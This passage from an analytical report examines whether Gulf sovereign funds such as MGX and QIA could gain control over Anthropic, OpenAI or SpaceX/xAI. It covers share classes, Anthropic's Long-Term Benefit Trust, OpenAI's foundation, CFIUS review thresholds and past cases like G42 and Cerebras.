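| Class F has lapsed | 2.4–4.6% | A majority of Class A votes |
| MGX buys all of Amazon's stock and most founders agree | 10–11% | The founders |

The last row shows what would happen if MGX bought Amazon's non-voting Class N shares. Class N stock generally converts into Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so MGX would get one vote per share. At the first day's closing price, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would cost about $188 billion, nearly four times the size of MGX Fund I. MGX would then be by far the largest voting shareholder, but it would still lose a vote against the founders.

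Even in a deadlock, MGX would need a large coalition. A majority of Class A is about 4.4 billion shares, and MGX, Menlo, Lightspeed and Coatue probably have 0.9 to 1.1 billion shares together. The rest would have to come from index funds, other institutions, small investors and the founders, who would still vote their Class A shares. MGX could tip a close vote, especially if many small shareholders did not vote, but so could any other investor of its size.

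Class A holders have one blocking right, because Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would worsen its rights. They could stop the founders from stripping Class A of its votes, but MGX would need the same majority of Class A to block the change. MGX also owns enough to sue the directors for neglecting Anthropic's public purpose, since the threshold at a listed company is 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Such a lawsuit might be expensive and embarrassing for Anthropic, but it would not give MGX any power to choose directors.

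#### The Trust, and who can override it

A Gulf holder that won a general shareholder vote would still get only a minority of Anthropic's board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority through its Class T shares, which have no expiry date. Four of the trust's five seats are filled. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them has a financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors without a shareholder vote.

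The Trust looked more exposed to investors while Anthropic was private, when large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked the labs' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not published the thresholds and warned that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to reach them. It argued that the threat of such a change could be enough to deter the trustees from doing anything investors disliked. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement publicly as part of its listing.

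The founders and employees can now overrule the Trust together, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Neither group could remove the Trust's majority alone. The founders' Class F shares carry no vote on the Trust's directors, so the founders would have to change the Trust's powers instead. That would require their consent as Class F holders, and it is probably one of the limited matters on which employees vote through their Class E shares.

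An outside shareholder has no part in this arrangement and can't buy one. Anthropic issues Class E only to its employees, and they lose it if they join a competitor. But employees also own ordinary shares, so they have a financial reason to listen if shareholders complain that the Trust is holding the company back. A Gulf fund that wanted the Trust gone would have to persuade most of the founders and a large part of the workforce, and would have no formal role in the decision.

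MGX would therefore have real influence over the choice of most of Anthropic's directors only if the founders deadlocked or left and the Trust lost its power or its independence. These two protections are partly linked, because the Trust matters more as founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and he considers it a good governance body, though not an AI safety body. If Class F lapsed, the people who choose the trustees would be the most important safeguard against any outside investor.

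### OpenAI: a foundation appoints the board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a business that could raise money. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose investors own ordinary equity instead of a capped share of profits. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which has the right to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and remove any of them at any time. These rights don't depend on the size of its stake, so the foundation keeps them as new investors dilute its shares.

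The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities in their states and could have challenged the restructuring. They agreed not to after OpenAI made several commitments. The foundation must keep its power to appoint and remove directors. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the board of the business. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

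These commitments protect OpenAI fairly well against a shareholder coalition. Even if MGX allied with every other investor, including Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon, the coalition could not appoint a director. If it managed to force one out, the foundation would name the replacement. Blocking a decision that needs a shareholder vote, such as a merger, would normally take about half the votes. Microsoft and SoftBank together own roughly a third of the company, so MGX's low single-digit stake would matter only if both of them and several other investors had already joined its side.

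Investors could gain the power to choose directors only if the foundation gave up its rights and the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it. Both are possible, since foundation directors can change their minds and both attorneys general are elected politicians. But the foundation would be giving up its main means of pursuing its charitable purpose, and the two states could take it to court.

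The more realistic weakness is that the foundation might keep its rights but be unable to use them. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. One reader of AI Lab Watch's article on Anthropic's Trust later argued that the OpenAI board's power was real, because the dismissal might have held under slightly different circumstances. Another replied that the board might have failed in every such case, for reasons outsiders could not see, such as the strength of Microsoft's position.

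Both readings fit the facts, but the events also suggest that Gulf investors have limited leverage. The staff and Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI because it would have struggled to survive without them. MGX had no stake at the time, and even now OpenAI could replace MGX's money much more easily than its own engineers.

If OpenAI listed its shares, it would have to publish its charter, voting rights and material contracts, so outsiders could check all this. The company does not plan to list before 2027, and until then MGX may have contractual rights that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's present share structure may also change before it lists, because companies are most likely to rewrite their share structure shortly before a listing. Anthropic, for example, created Class F immediately before its own offering.

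### SpaceX: one man's votes

xAI's Gulf investors now hold stock in a company that Musk controls outright. SpaceX sells the public Class A shares with one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Musk has about 82 per cent of all votes. SpaceX's table of shareholders gives 84.4 per cent because it counts shares he could get by exercising options.

Humain's stake of about 0.25 per cent, or some 33 million shares, carries 0.05 per cent of the votes. Even a Gulf fund with just under 5 per cent of the Class A shares, the threshold for reporting a holding, would have less than 0.6 per cent of the votes. All the shareholders except Musk together have under 18 per cent.

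Class B holders also elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of eight. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and they have a separate vote on certain mergers and on changes to their own rights. Musk owns more than 90 per cent of Class B. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, but its charter opts out of the other class votes that Texas law would have given shareholders. Its Class A holders therefore lack the blocking right that Anthropic's have under Delaware law.

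Gulf funds cannot buy Class B shares in SpaceX. The company may issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities, and a Class B share becomes Class A when its holder sells it. With some exceptions, the same happens if the holder pledges the share for a loan or gives someone else the right to vote it. A Gulf bank that lent Musk money against his Class B stock would therefore get only Class A votes if it seized the collateral.

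Each Class B share Musk sells becomes a one-vote share, but he would have to sell about 3.8 billion of his 5.2 billion Class B shares, worth more than $500 billion at the listing price, to fall below half of all votes. Even then, he would own about three-quarters of the remaining Class B stock and so would still choose most of the board. He has also agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the offering. About a quarter of his Class B shares are restricted stock that he could forfeit if SpaceX misses certain targets, but without them he would still have about 78 per cent of the votes.

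If Musk died, control of SpaceX could pass to heirs who have never run the company. Class B shares can pass to family members and estate trusts without losing their extra votes, and the right to elect most of the directors lasts as long as a single Class B share exists. Anthropic's founder control, by contrast, will end when enough people leave.

SpaceX also restricts the lesser rights of minority shareholders. An investor must own at least 3 per cent of the company, worth more than $50 billion at the listing price, to sue its directors on the company's behalf. To put a proposal to a shareholder meeting, an investor must approach the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Everyone other than Musk together holds less than 18 per cent, so nobody can do that without approaching Musk. Shareholders need half of the votes to call a special meeting.

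The description of SpaceX's stock sets no limit on foreign ownership. But some of SpaceX's government contracts require security clearances for its facilities, and a cleared company must report under US rules any foreign holder of 5 per cent or more of its stock. Export-control law also requires SpaceX to get a licence before sharing controlled rocket and satellite technology with foreigners, whether or not they own shares. These rules restrict foreign control and access to technology, but they would not stop a Gulf fund from buying more Class A stock on the market.

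So no coalition of other shareholders could change a director or block a decision that Musk supports. A Gulf investor would need Musk's support, which would be enough on its own.

### Fewer people to persuade

The same structures that stop a Gulf fund from outvoting the founders also reduce the number of people it has to win over. At SpaceX, that number is one. At Anthropic, four founders can settle most general votes. At OpenAI, the foundation's board has fewer than ten directors, and a majority of them can replace the whole board of the business. A rich, patient investor who is good at persuading people might prefer this to a company with thousands of independent shareholders.

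American pension funds have made a related complaint about SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reported that CalPERS, which invests for California's public employees, and two New York officials objected to the voting rules before the company published its prospectus. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large investors, followed with a letter. *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) argued for one vote per share, or at least for an end to the extra votes within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. The letter was about accountability in general and did not mention Gulf money, but its argument applies here too. If Musk gave a Gulf government favourable treatment that harmed SpaceX, other shareholders could not vote him out, and few of them could sue.

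Dispersed ownership has its own risk, because it lets a very small investor win board seats. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil and got three of its candidates onto the board, after the big index fund managers backed some of them. MGX's percentage stake in Anthropic is many times larger. If Anthropic had one vote per share and no Trust, MGX could run the same kind of campaign. But it would have to file documents, name candidates and convince American fund managers that the candidates would be good for the company, all in public, whereas an investor can talk to a founder in private.

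Founder control protects well against a takeover but much less against an investor quietly persuading the founder, especially if no one else has to agree. At Anthropic, a founder who wanted to accommodate an investor would need the support of three colleagues in a general vote, and the directors elected by the Trust could still refuse. OpenAI's foundation has several directors, and two attorneys general monitor it. Musk has no comparable check at xAI, and he has done business with Gulf investors for years, including Qatar's fund and Kingdom Holding, which backed his purchase of Twitter.

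The people in control can also give an investor new rights. SpaceX's board may create up to 2.4 billion preferred shares and set their voting rights without asking shareholders, although stock exchange rules generally require a shareholder vote if an issue reaches 20 per cent of the existing shares or votes. The board, which Musk elects, could use these shares to give a Gulf fund a board seat or a veto in a future deal without anyone else's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer an investor similar terms by contract, and as a listed company Anthropic would have to disclose any material terms.

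## Which investments can CFIUS review?

CFIUS can review a Gulf fund's stake in a frontier lab only if the stake gives the fund control of the company, a board seat or the right to observe board meetings, or certain kinds of technical access or involvement in decisions. The size of the investment matters very little. A fund could buy $20 billion of Anthropic's ordinary shares without falling under the law, while a $1 million investment that came with the right to observe board meetings would almost certainly be covered.

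The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, applies these tests. It may consider only national security, so an investor's human rights record counts only if it bears on security.

### How a review works

The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee. The other members are the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat for the committee. The committee weighs that threat alongside the American company's vulnerabilities and the likely consequences for national security, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

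For most deals, the parties choose whether to file. They can submit a short declaration or a full notice:

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a full notice, no conclusion, or a review that CFIUS starts itself |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days | Clearance or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, with or without conditions, or referral to the President |
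| President's decision | 15 days | No action, suspension, prohibition or a forced sale |

Reviews can take longer than these limits suggest. Parties can withdraw a notice and refile it, which restarts the clock, and they did so with 51 of the 207 notices in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The clock also stopped for more than 120 days that year because Congress had not funded the government. Excluding those days, CFIUS still cleared 67 per cent of deals in the first stage.

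The mildest remedy is a mitigation agreement, which lets a deal go ahead under binding conditions, such as limits on what information the investor can see. CFIUS adopted mitigation measures for about 12 per cent of the notices filed in 2025. If no conditions would be enough, the parties can abandon the deal or leave the decision to the President, who can prohibit it or make the investor sell what it has already bought. The President must first find that there is credible evidence the investor might act in a way that threatens national security, and that no other law gives adequate protection. Courts cannot review those findings, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that an investor must have a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

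CFIUS can also open a review on its own initiative at any time after a deal has closed, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). But it normally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared unless the parties misled the committee or broke a mitigation agreement, so investors have a reason to file even when they don't have to. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an investor has filed, because the committee must keep even the existence of a filing confidential.

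### Control in the legal sense

CFIUS has the widest powers over deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. The legal definition in *§ 800.208 Control*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets no minimum stake. An investor has control if it has power over important company matters, even if it never uses that power or holds it through informal arrangements rather than votes, board seats or contracts. Those matters include selling the main assets, closing research facilities, approving the budget, entering new lines of business, and hiring or firing senior managers or staff with access to sensitive technology.

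In the official examples, a foreign investor with 7 per cent of a company controls it if the investor can also terminate significant contracts. An investor with 9 per cent has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13 per cent and one of seven board seats does not control the company if its other rights are only standard protections for minority shareholders. These protections include the power to block a sale of the whole business and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution.

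By this standard, a Gulf fund that could veto OpenAI's model releases would probably control OpenAI in the legal sense, even with 1 per cent of the shares. MGX's ordinary votes at Anthropic fall far short of control.

When CFIUS assesses control, it considers whether one government directs several of the investors. Abu Dhabi's MGX, Mubadala and International Holding Company therefore could not avoid the control test by dividing a large stake among themselves. CFIUS would count Qatar's stake with Abu Dhabi's only if the two were acting together.

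Under the regulations, a stake of 10 per cent or less of the votes also does not amount to control if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment. According to CustomsMobile's *Title 31*, a reprint of the regulations, an investment is not passive if it brings a board seat or technical access, or if the investor develops any purpose beyond passive investment. Gulf funds also want to build AI industries at home, so CFIUS could argue that they are not purely passive. Even then, CFIUS could review a 1.5 per cent stake only if it found that the stake brought either control or one of the lesser rights that the law covers.

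### Covered investments

Until 2018, CFIUS could not review foreign investments that did not give the investor control. Congress extended the law to some minority stakes that year, and in November the Treasury Department began applying the change to certain critical technologies through a pilot programme. The full rules have applied since February 2020.

These rules apply only to a TID US business, which deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A non-controlling stake in such a business is a covered investment, under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, if it gives the investor any of the following:

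- access to material non-public technical information;
- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data.

"Involvement" is defined broadly and includes advising whoever makes the decision. "Substantive decisions" include those about research budgets, security procedures and strategic partnerships. "Technical information" is defined much more narrowly, as unpublished knowledge that is needed to make a critical technology or that describes how critical infrastructure works. The definition expressly excludes financial information, so the forecasts that MGX may have seen before it co-led rounds at Anthropic and OpenAI would not make its investments reviewable.

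### Do the labs qualify?

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is clearly a TID US business because it makes space launch vehicles, which are on the US Munitions List. eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* includes everything on that list. The Gulf funds that received SpaceX shares in the merger did not have a covered investment unless they also had special rights, such as an observer seat.

CFIUS's authority to review investments in an AI lab that doesn't also build rockets depends largely on whether the lab's models count as critical technology. Items on the Commerce Department's export control list count if the department controls them for certain reasons, including regional stability. In January 2025, the department added model weights to that list under the code 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It left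 out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight models, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department's stated reason for the control was regional stability, so the most advanced closed models were critical technology while the control applied.

Companies were supposed to comply with the control from 15 May 2025, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the official in charge of export controls told his staff that month not to enforce the rule. But it remained legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which advised companies with covered weights to keep checking their deals against it. The department rescinded it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*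 (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed.

Model weights no longer have their own export control, though sanctions and other general export rules still apply. But QIA and MGX made all their purchases in Anthropic's private rounds while that control was still in the regulations. If any of those deals had included a board seat or access to training methods, it would have been a covered investment in a critical technology company, and the parties would have had to file with CFIUS. The later rescission would not have cancelled that duty, because CFIUS judges what counts as critical technology by the date of the agreement.

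A lab may also qualify through the chips it designs. OpenAI has been designing its own AI processor with Broadcom, and the most powerful AI chips are on the control list for reasons of regional stability. That would make OpenAI a designer of critical technology without making its language models critical technology.

#### The personal data route

OpenAI and Anthropic most surely qualify because of the personal data they collect. A company qualifies if it has collected certain kinds of identifiable data on more than one million people within the past year and some of them are US citizens. These include data on physical or mental health, signs of financial distress, and location data from phones. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. Anthropic has fewer consumer users, but more than a million of them have almost certainly discussed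 their health with Claude. A company that collects such data on fewer people still qualifies if it tailors its products to national security agencies, as both labs have.

Chatbot conversations do not fit the separate category for private messages, because it covers services whose main purpose is to let people talk to each other. X, which SpaceX also owns, is a better fit. CFIUS has not published a ruling on chatbots, but its leaders have raised concerns about data in AI. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of the committee's work, said in June that one question was whether biotechnology models were training on personal data that someone could misuse, according to MLex (2026).

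If a lab qualifies only through personal data, the law covers board rights and involvement in data decisions much more fully than involvement in decisions about models. An investor with a formal right to advise on whether to train on users' conversations would have a covered investment, because that decision concerns the use of personal data. A right to advise on when to release a model, or what it should refuse to do, would not make the investment covered unless the decision also involved critical technology or users' data. If the investor could veto the release, it would probably have control in the legal sense. Since the November rescission, a right only to be consulted about models has generally met neither the test for a covered investment nor the test for control.

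### When the parties must file, and who is exempt

eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing at least 30 days before closing in two situations. One is when a foreign investor acquires 25 per cent or more of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign state holds 49 per cent or more of that investor. For a private fund, the 49 per cent refers to the state's share of the managing firm, not its share of the money, under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*. QIA is wholly state-owned, but no Gulf fund is close to 25 per cent of a lab's votes. At Anthropic, a quarter of the general votes means just over half of the Class A shares, which would cost more than $400 billion at the first day's closing price.

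The other situation has no minimum percentage. The parties must file if the deal gives the investor control or is a covered investment, and if the company makes critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor. This applies to SpaceX's rocket technology when an Emirati fund invests. It could also apply to OpenAI's chip designs because, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the November export rule restored licence requirements for advanced AI chips and related technology in a group of countries that includes the Gulf states. The penalty for failing to file is up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

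An investor cannot postpone the filing deadline by paying first and receiving the rights later. Under Treasury guidance analysed by the law firm Covington (2023), a deal is complete as soon as any ownership interest changes hands.

Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can be exempt from the rules on covered investments, though not from those on control. The Treasury Department's *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations?* attributes the choice of countries mainly to intelligence sharing and close ties between defence industries. No Gulf state is on the list, so a qualifying British pension fund could take an observer seat at Anthropic without falling under CFIUS's jurisdiction, but QIA could not. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that a fast track for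 frequent investors is planned for 2027. It would streamline reviews but would not add any country to the list.

Gulf money can also reach a lab through an American venture capital fund. Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a Gulf investor can sit on such a fund's advisory committee without making a covered investment if the fund's manager is not a foreign person and makes the decisions alone, and if the investor gets no technical information or other covered rights. MGX Fund I, by contrast, has a manager in Abu Dhabi, so it counts as foreign no matter how many American pension funds invest in it.

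### Three cases

Suppose that an Abu Dhabi fund invests in a lab on one of three sets of terms:

| Terms | Control in the legal sense? | Covered investment? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of the votes, no special rights | No | No | No |
| 1.5%, with regular technical briefings | No | Only if the briefings cover how to make a critical technology or how critical infrastructure works | If the investment is covered and the lab's critical technology needs an export licence for the UAE |
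| 12%, with an observer seat | Almost certainly not | Yes | If the lab's critical technology needs an export licence for the UAE |

The fund with no special rights resembles MGX at Anthropic, as far as public documents show. CFIUS could not block this investment or attach conditions to it, even if the fund paid $20 billion and the intelligence agencies distrusted it. The only exception would be a deal designed to evade the law, for example through a secret agreement. The same rules apply to bankruptcy sales, so CFIUS could have reviewed Mubadala's purchase from the FTX estate if the shares came with a covered right. If they were non-voting shares with no other rights attached, the purchase was outside the committee's jurisdiction.

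Technical briefings are the hardest of the three to judge. In one official example, an investor learns only that a company has finished a prototype of a critical technology. That does not count as technical information because it includes no technical details. In another, the investor can read the source code of an industrial control system for a large oil pipeline, which does count. A briefing on how SpaceX builds its engines would clearly be covered, and so would one on the design of OpenAI's chip if the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list.

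A briefing on how Anthropic trains Claude probably would not be covered today, even if it revealed the lab's most valuable methods. The methods count only if they are needed to make something the law treats as critical technology, and Claude's weights no longer qualify. In February 2026 the same briefing would very likely have been covered. The committee could still claim jurisdiction if the meetings let the fund advise on users' data, because advising counts as involvement.

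The fund has 12 per cent and an observer seat, which is less than the investor in the official example, who held 13 per cent and a full board seat without having control. At all three labs, others have the deciding votes. But the observer seat makes the fund's stake a covered investment, and would do so even at 0.1 per cent. At OpenAI's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 12 per cent stake would cost $150 billion, three times the size of MGX Fund I, though the observer seat might add nothing to the price.

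If the parties did not have to file, they could still do so voluntarily. A fund investing $150 billion would be reckless not to, because CFIUS could open a review years later. The committee could clear the deal or demand changes, such as having the observer leave the room when directors discuss users' data. The fund could also give up its observer seat and keep its shares. CFIUS would then have no power to review the investment, as long as the fund had no other covered rights.

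### Shares bought on an exchange

The regulations contain no general exemption for shares bought on a stock exchange. But a buyer on Nasdaq gets only the votes, public reports and any dividends that every other shareholder gets, and none of these makes a stake a covered investment. Gulf funds can therefore keep adding to their holdings in Anthropic or SpaceX this way without a review, as long as they do not approach control.

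New rights granted to a foreign investor after it invests can be subject to CFIUS review, even if no shares change hands. In an official example, a foreign investor buys 10 per cent of a TID US business with no special rights, and the company later lets it appoint a director. CFIUS can review the new right. If Anthropic gave MGX an observer seat in 2028, CFIUS could review the arrangement then. Collecting voting proxies from other shareholders also counts as a transaction, so CFIUS could review a campaign for control even if the investor bought no shares.

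A very large stake might become reviewable without any new contract. "Control" can come from a "dominant minority" of the votes when the other shareholders are numerous and scattered. If MGX bought all of Amazon's Anthropic stock, it would have 20 to 22 per cent of the Class A votes. That stake would not be dominant while most founders voted together. If the founders' Class F share lapsed, the stake might become dominant, and CFIUS would have a good argument that the original purchase "could result" in control, which is enough for a review. It is less clear whether the lapse itself would count as a new transaction if MGX had bought its shares years before and done nothing since.

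### Rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain has had a much stricter system since 4 January 2022, according to JD Supra. Investors must notify the government before they acquire more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can also call in smaller acquisitions for review if they give an investor "material influence" over a company's policy. This test is closer to the ordinary meaning of influence than anything in the American rules, and it applies whether or not the influence concerns data or technology.

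In the European Union, national governments decide whether to allow foreign investments. France requires investors from outside Europe to get approval before they pass 25 per cent of the votes in a company working on sensitive technologies, including AI, or 10 per cent if the company is listed. MGX is working with Mistral, the leading French AI lab, on a planned data centre campus near Paris. A small, passive stake in Mistral itself would not need approval under these thresholds. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a regulation that would require every member state to screen foreign investments in some sensitive sectors, including AI.

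### What the law does not reach

CFIUS reviews transactions, so it cannot review a lab's hope of future investment. Suppose a fund has joined five rounds, never asked for special rights, and told the lab it might join a sixth. None of its investments is reviewable unless together they give it control. Even a contractual right to buy into later rounds would not amount to control, because the regulations treat that right as a protection for the investor. But a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars a year may depend on the investor using that right.

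The law doesn't cover most commercial contracts either. A Gulf government could become one of a lab's largest customers, or rent it computing power, without acquiring any interest in the company. CFIUS could consider such a contract if it came with shares and gave the investor power over important decisions, but it normally couldn't review the contract alone. Export controls fill part of this gap, because sending the most advanced chips to a data centre in the Gulf requires a licence from the Commerce Department. But that licence doesn't cover what a lab might do to please a valuable customer.

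Influence over people is the hardest kind for the law to cover. An investor might become friends with a founder, offer a senior researcher a well-paid job or put money into an executive's other companies. The definition of involvement includes the "ability" to advise a decision-maker as well as the formal right, so CFIUS could argue that regular private conversations count. It would have to show that the conversations were connected to the investment and concerned personal data, critical technology or critical infrastructure. A conversation about how a model should describe Gulf politics would not qualify.

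Such a conversation also wouldn't fit easily among the risks the committee usually considers. *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises eight common risks that the Treasury listed in July 2026, including technology transfer, cybersecurity, personal data and product integrity. Product integrity comes closest, since a foreign owner might tamper with a product, but a founder who changes a model to please an investor is making a decision about his own company's product. To intervene, the President would need credible evidence that the investor itself might act in a way that threatens national security.

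## How has Washington treated Gulf money in sensitive technology?

Washington has let most of the best-known Gulf investments in sensitive American companies go ahead, sometimes only after the investor gave up voting rights or cut its ties with China. The exceptions are a ports deal that Congress stopped in 2006 and a Saudi fund's stake in a chip start-up, which the fund reportedly had to sell in 2023. There appears to be no public record of a filing for a Gulf stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI with CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, but the committee works in secret, so this is weak evidence that nobody filed.

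### From ports to chips

In 2006 the state-owned company Dubai Ports World paid about $6.8 billion for the British ports group P&O, whose holdings included terminals in six American ports. CFIUS cleared the purchase after a short review, and the company gave the Department of Homeland Security written security assurances. But members of Congress from both parties objected to an Arab government running American ports less than five years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which two of the hijackers were Emirati. President George W. Bush defended the UAE as an ally and threatened to veto any law against the deal. After a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block it, the company agreed to sell the American terminals, which the insurer AIG bought.

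Congress changed the law in 2007. Since then, CFIUS has normally had to conduct a full investigation when a foreign government takes control of an American business, and it reports to Congress on the cases it completes. The affair showed Gulf funds that the committee's approval is not enough if a deal becomes a political issue. A small stake without board seats attracts much less attention.

Elon Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter in October 2022 tested how Washington would treat minority investors. Prince Alwaleed and his Kingdom Holding kept shares worth about $1.9 billion instead of selling them to Musk, which made them the second-largest shareholder. QIA contributed $375 million. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, asked CFIUS to investigate whether the Saudi government could use the stake to see users' data or restrict political speech. That August, a US jury had convicted a former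 Twitter employee of spying for Saudi Arabia.

The *Washington Post* reported that Treasury officials were considering whether they had the authority to review the deal, and that anyone who invested at least $250 million would receive confidential company information. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen first said she saw no basis for an investigation, then said she had misspoken. Both Gulf investors kept their shares, which later became xAI shares and then SpaceX shares. If officials did consider the stakes in 2022, they could hardly have foreseen that the social network would become part of a frontier lab.

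The chip start-up Rain AI had closer ties to the labs. Sam Altman had invested in Rain, and OpenAI had signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the oil company Saudi Aramco, led Rain's $25 million funding round in 2022. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had made the fund sell its shares after a CFIUS review. An American venture capital firm bought them.

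The government has not explained why it forced the sale, and the terms of the investment are not public. One possible reason is that the lead investor in a small start-up often gets a board seat or regular contact with the engineers. Another is that American officials were worried at the time that chip technology could reach China through the Gulf. The forced sale came well after the funding round had closed, and Anthropic's round in May 2026 was 2,600 times as large.

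### G42, Microsoft and Cerebras

In 2024 American officials put conditions on an American investment in a Gulf company. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in Abu Dhabi's G42, G42 had to cut off the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025). Because the investor was American, this was not an ordinary case for CFIUS. Washington's leverage came mainly from G42's need for American chips, which require export licences.

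Whether G42 really broke with China is disputed. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, cites press reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm. It also cites reports that US intelligence had caught G42 supplying technology that China used to improve its missiles. Inspectors can check a data centre for remaining Huawei equipment much more easily than they can check whether another company in Abu Dhabi has taken over G42's relationship with China.

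G42's investment in the Californian chipmaker Cerebras went through CFIUS. G42 provided more than 80 per cent of Cerebras's revenue and planned to buy more than 22 million of its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). NBC Miami put the price at $335 million, or about $15 a share. The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. They later made the shares non-voting, argued that the committee no longer needed to review the deal, and asked in September 2024 to withdraw their notice.

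Cerebras had to delay its stock market listing, and a national security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) was still under way in late March 2025, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). On 31 March, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. It did not say whether the committee had imposed conditions.

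Giving up the votes may have helped, but it was not enough by itself, because the case took about six more months. Votes were probably never the main concern. A customer that provides four-fifths of a chipmaker's revenue has influence over it even without owning shares, and buying non-voting stock did not change G42's history with Huawei.

Non-voting shares may later become voting shares. Cerebras (2026) described a non-voting class of stock, Class N, in the registration statement for its second attempt at a listing. Each Class N share can convert into one voting share. If G42's shares are Class N, it could eventually regain its votes. Those votes would give it little influence, because a third class with 20 votes per share was due to hold about 99.2 per cent of the voting power after the listing.

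### A faster route for trusted investors

A month after taking office, President Trump changed the official approach with his America First Investment Policy, a memorandum of 21 February 2025. It promised easier access to American assets for investors who could show their independence from China. It welcomed passive investments from all foreigners, meaning stakes without votes, board seats, influence over management or access to unpublished technology. It also directed the Treasury to create a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. According to Pillsbury, the memorandum expressly included sovereign wealth funds and "advanced technology", on condition that the investors avoid partnering with America's adversaries.

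The Treasury announced the resulting Known Investor Program in May 2025. It first ran a confidential pilot with a sample of foreign investors that often file with CFIUS, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). These investors filled in a questionnaire that required more information than an ordinary filing. In February 2026 the Treasury published a proposal and invited comments until 18 March. The full programme is due to start in 2027.

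Under the proposal, an investor must have made at least three separate filings with CFIUS in the previous three years, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*. It must also disclose its business operations in adversary countries and any purchases of certain hardware or software from them, according to Sidley's *US Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a Fast-Track CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The US Treasury says checking an investor's distance from adversaries is a "central part" of the programme. This could be awkward for Gulf funds such as Mubadala, which has an office in Beijing, and QIA, which agreed to buy a tenth of one of China's largest fund managers.

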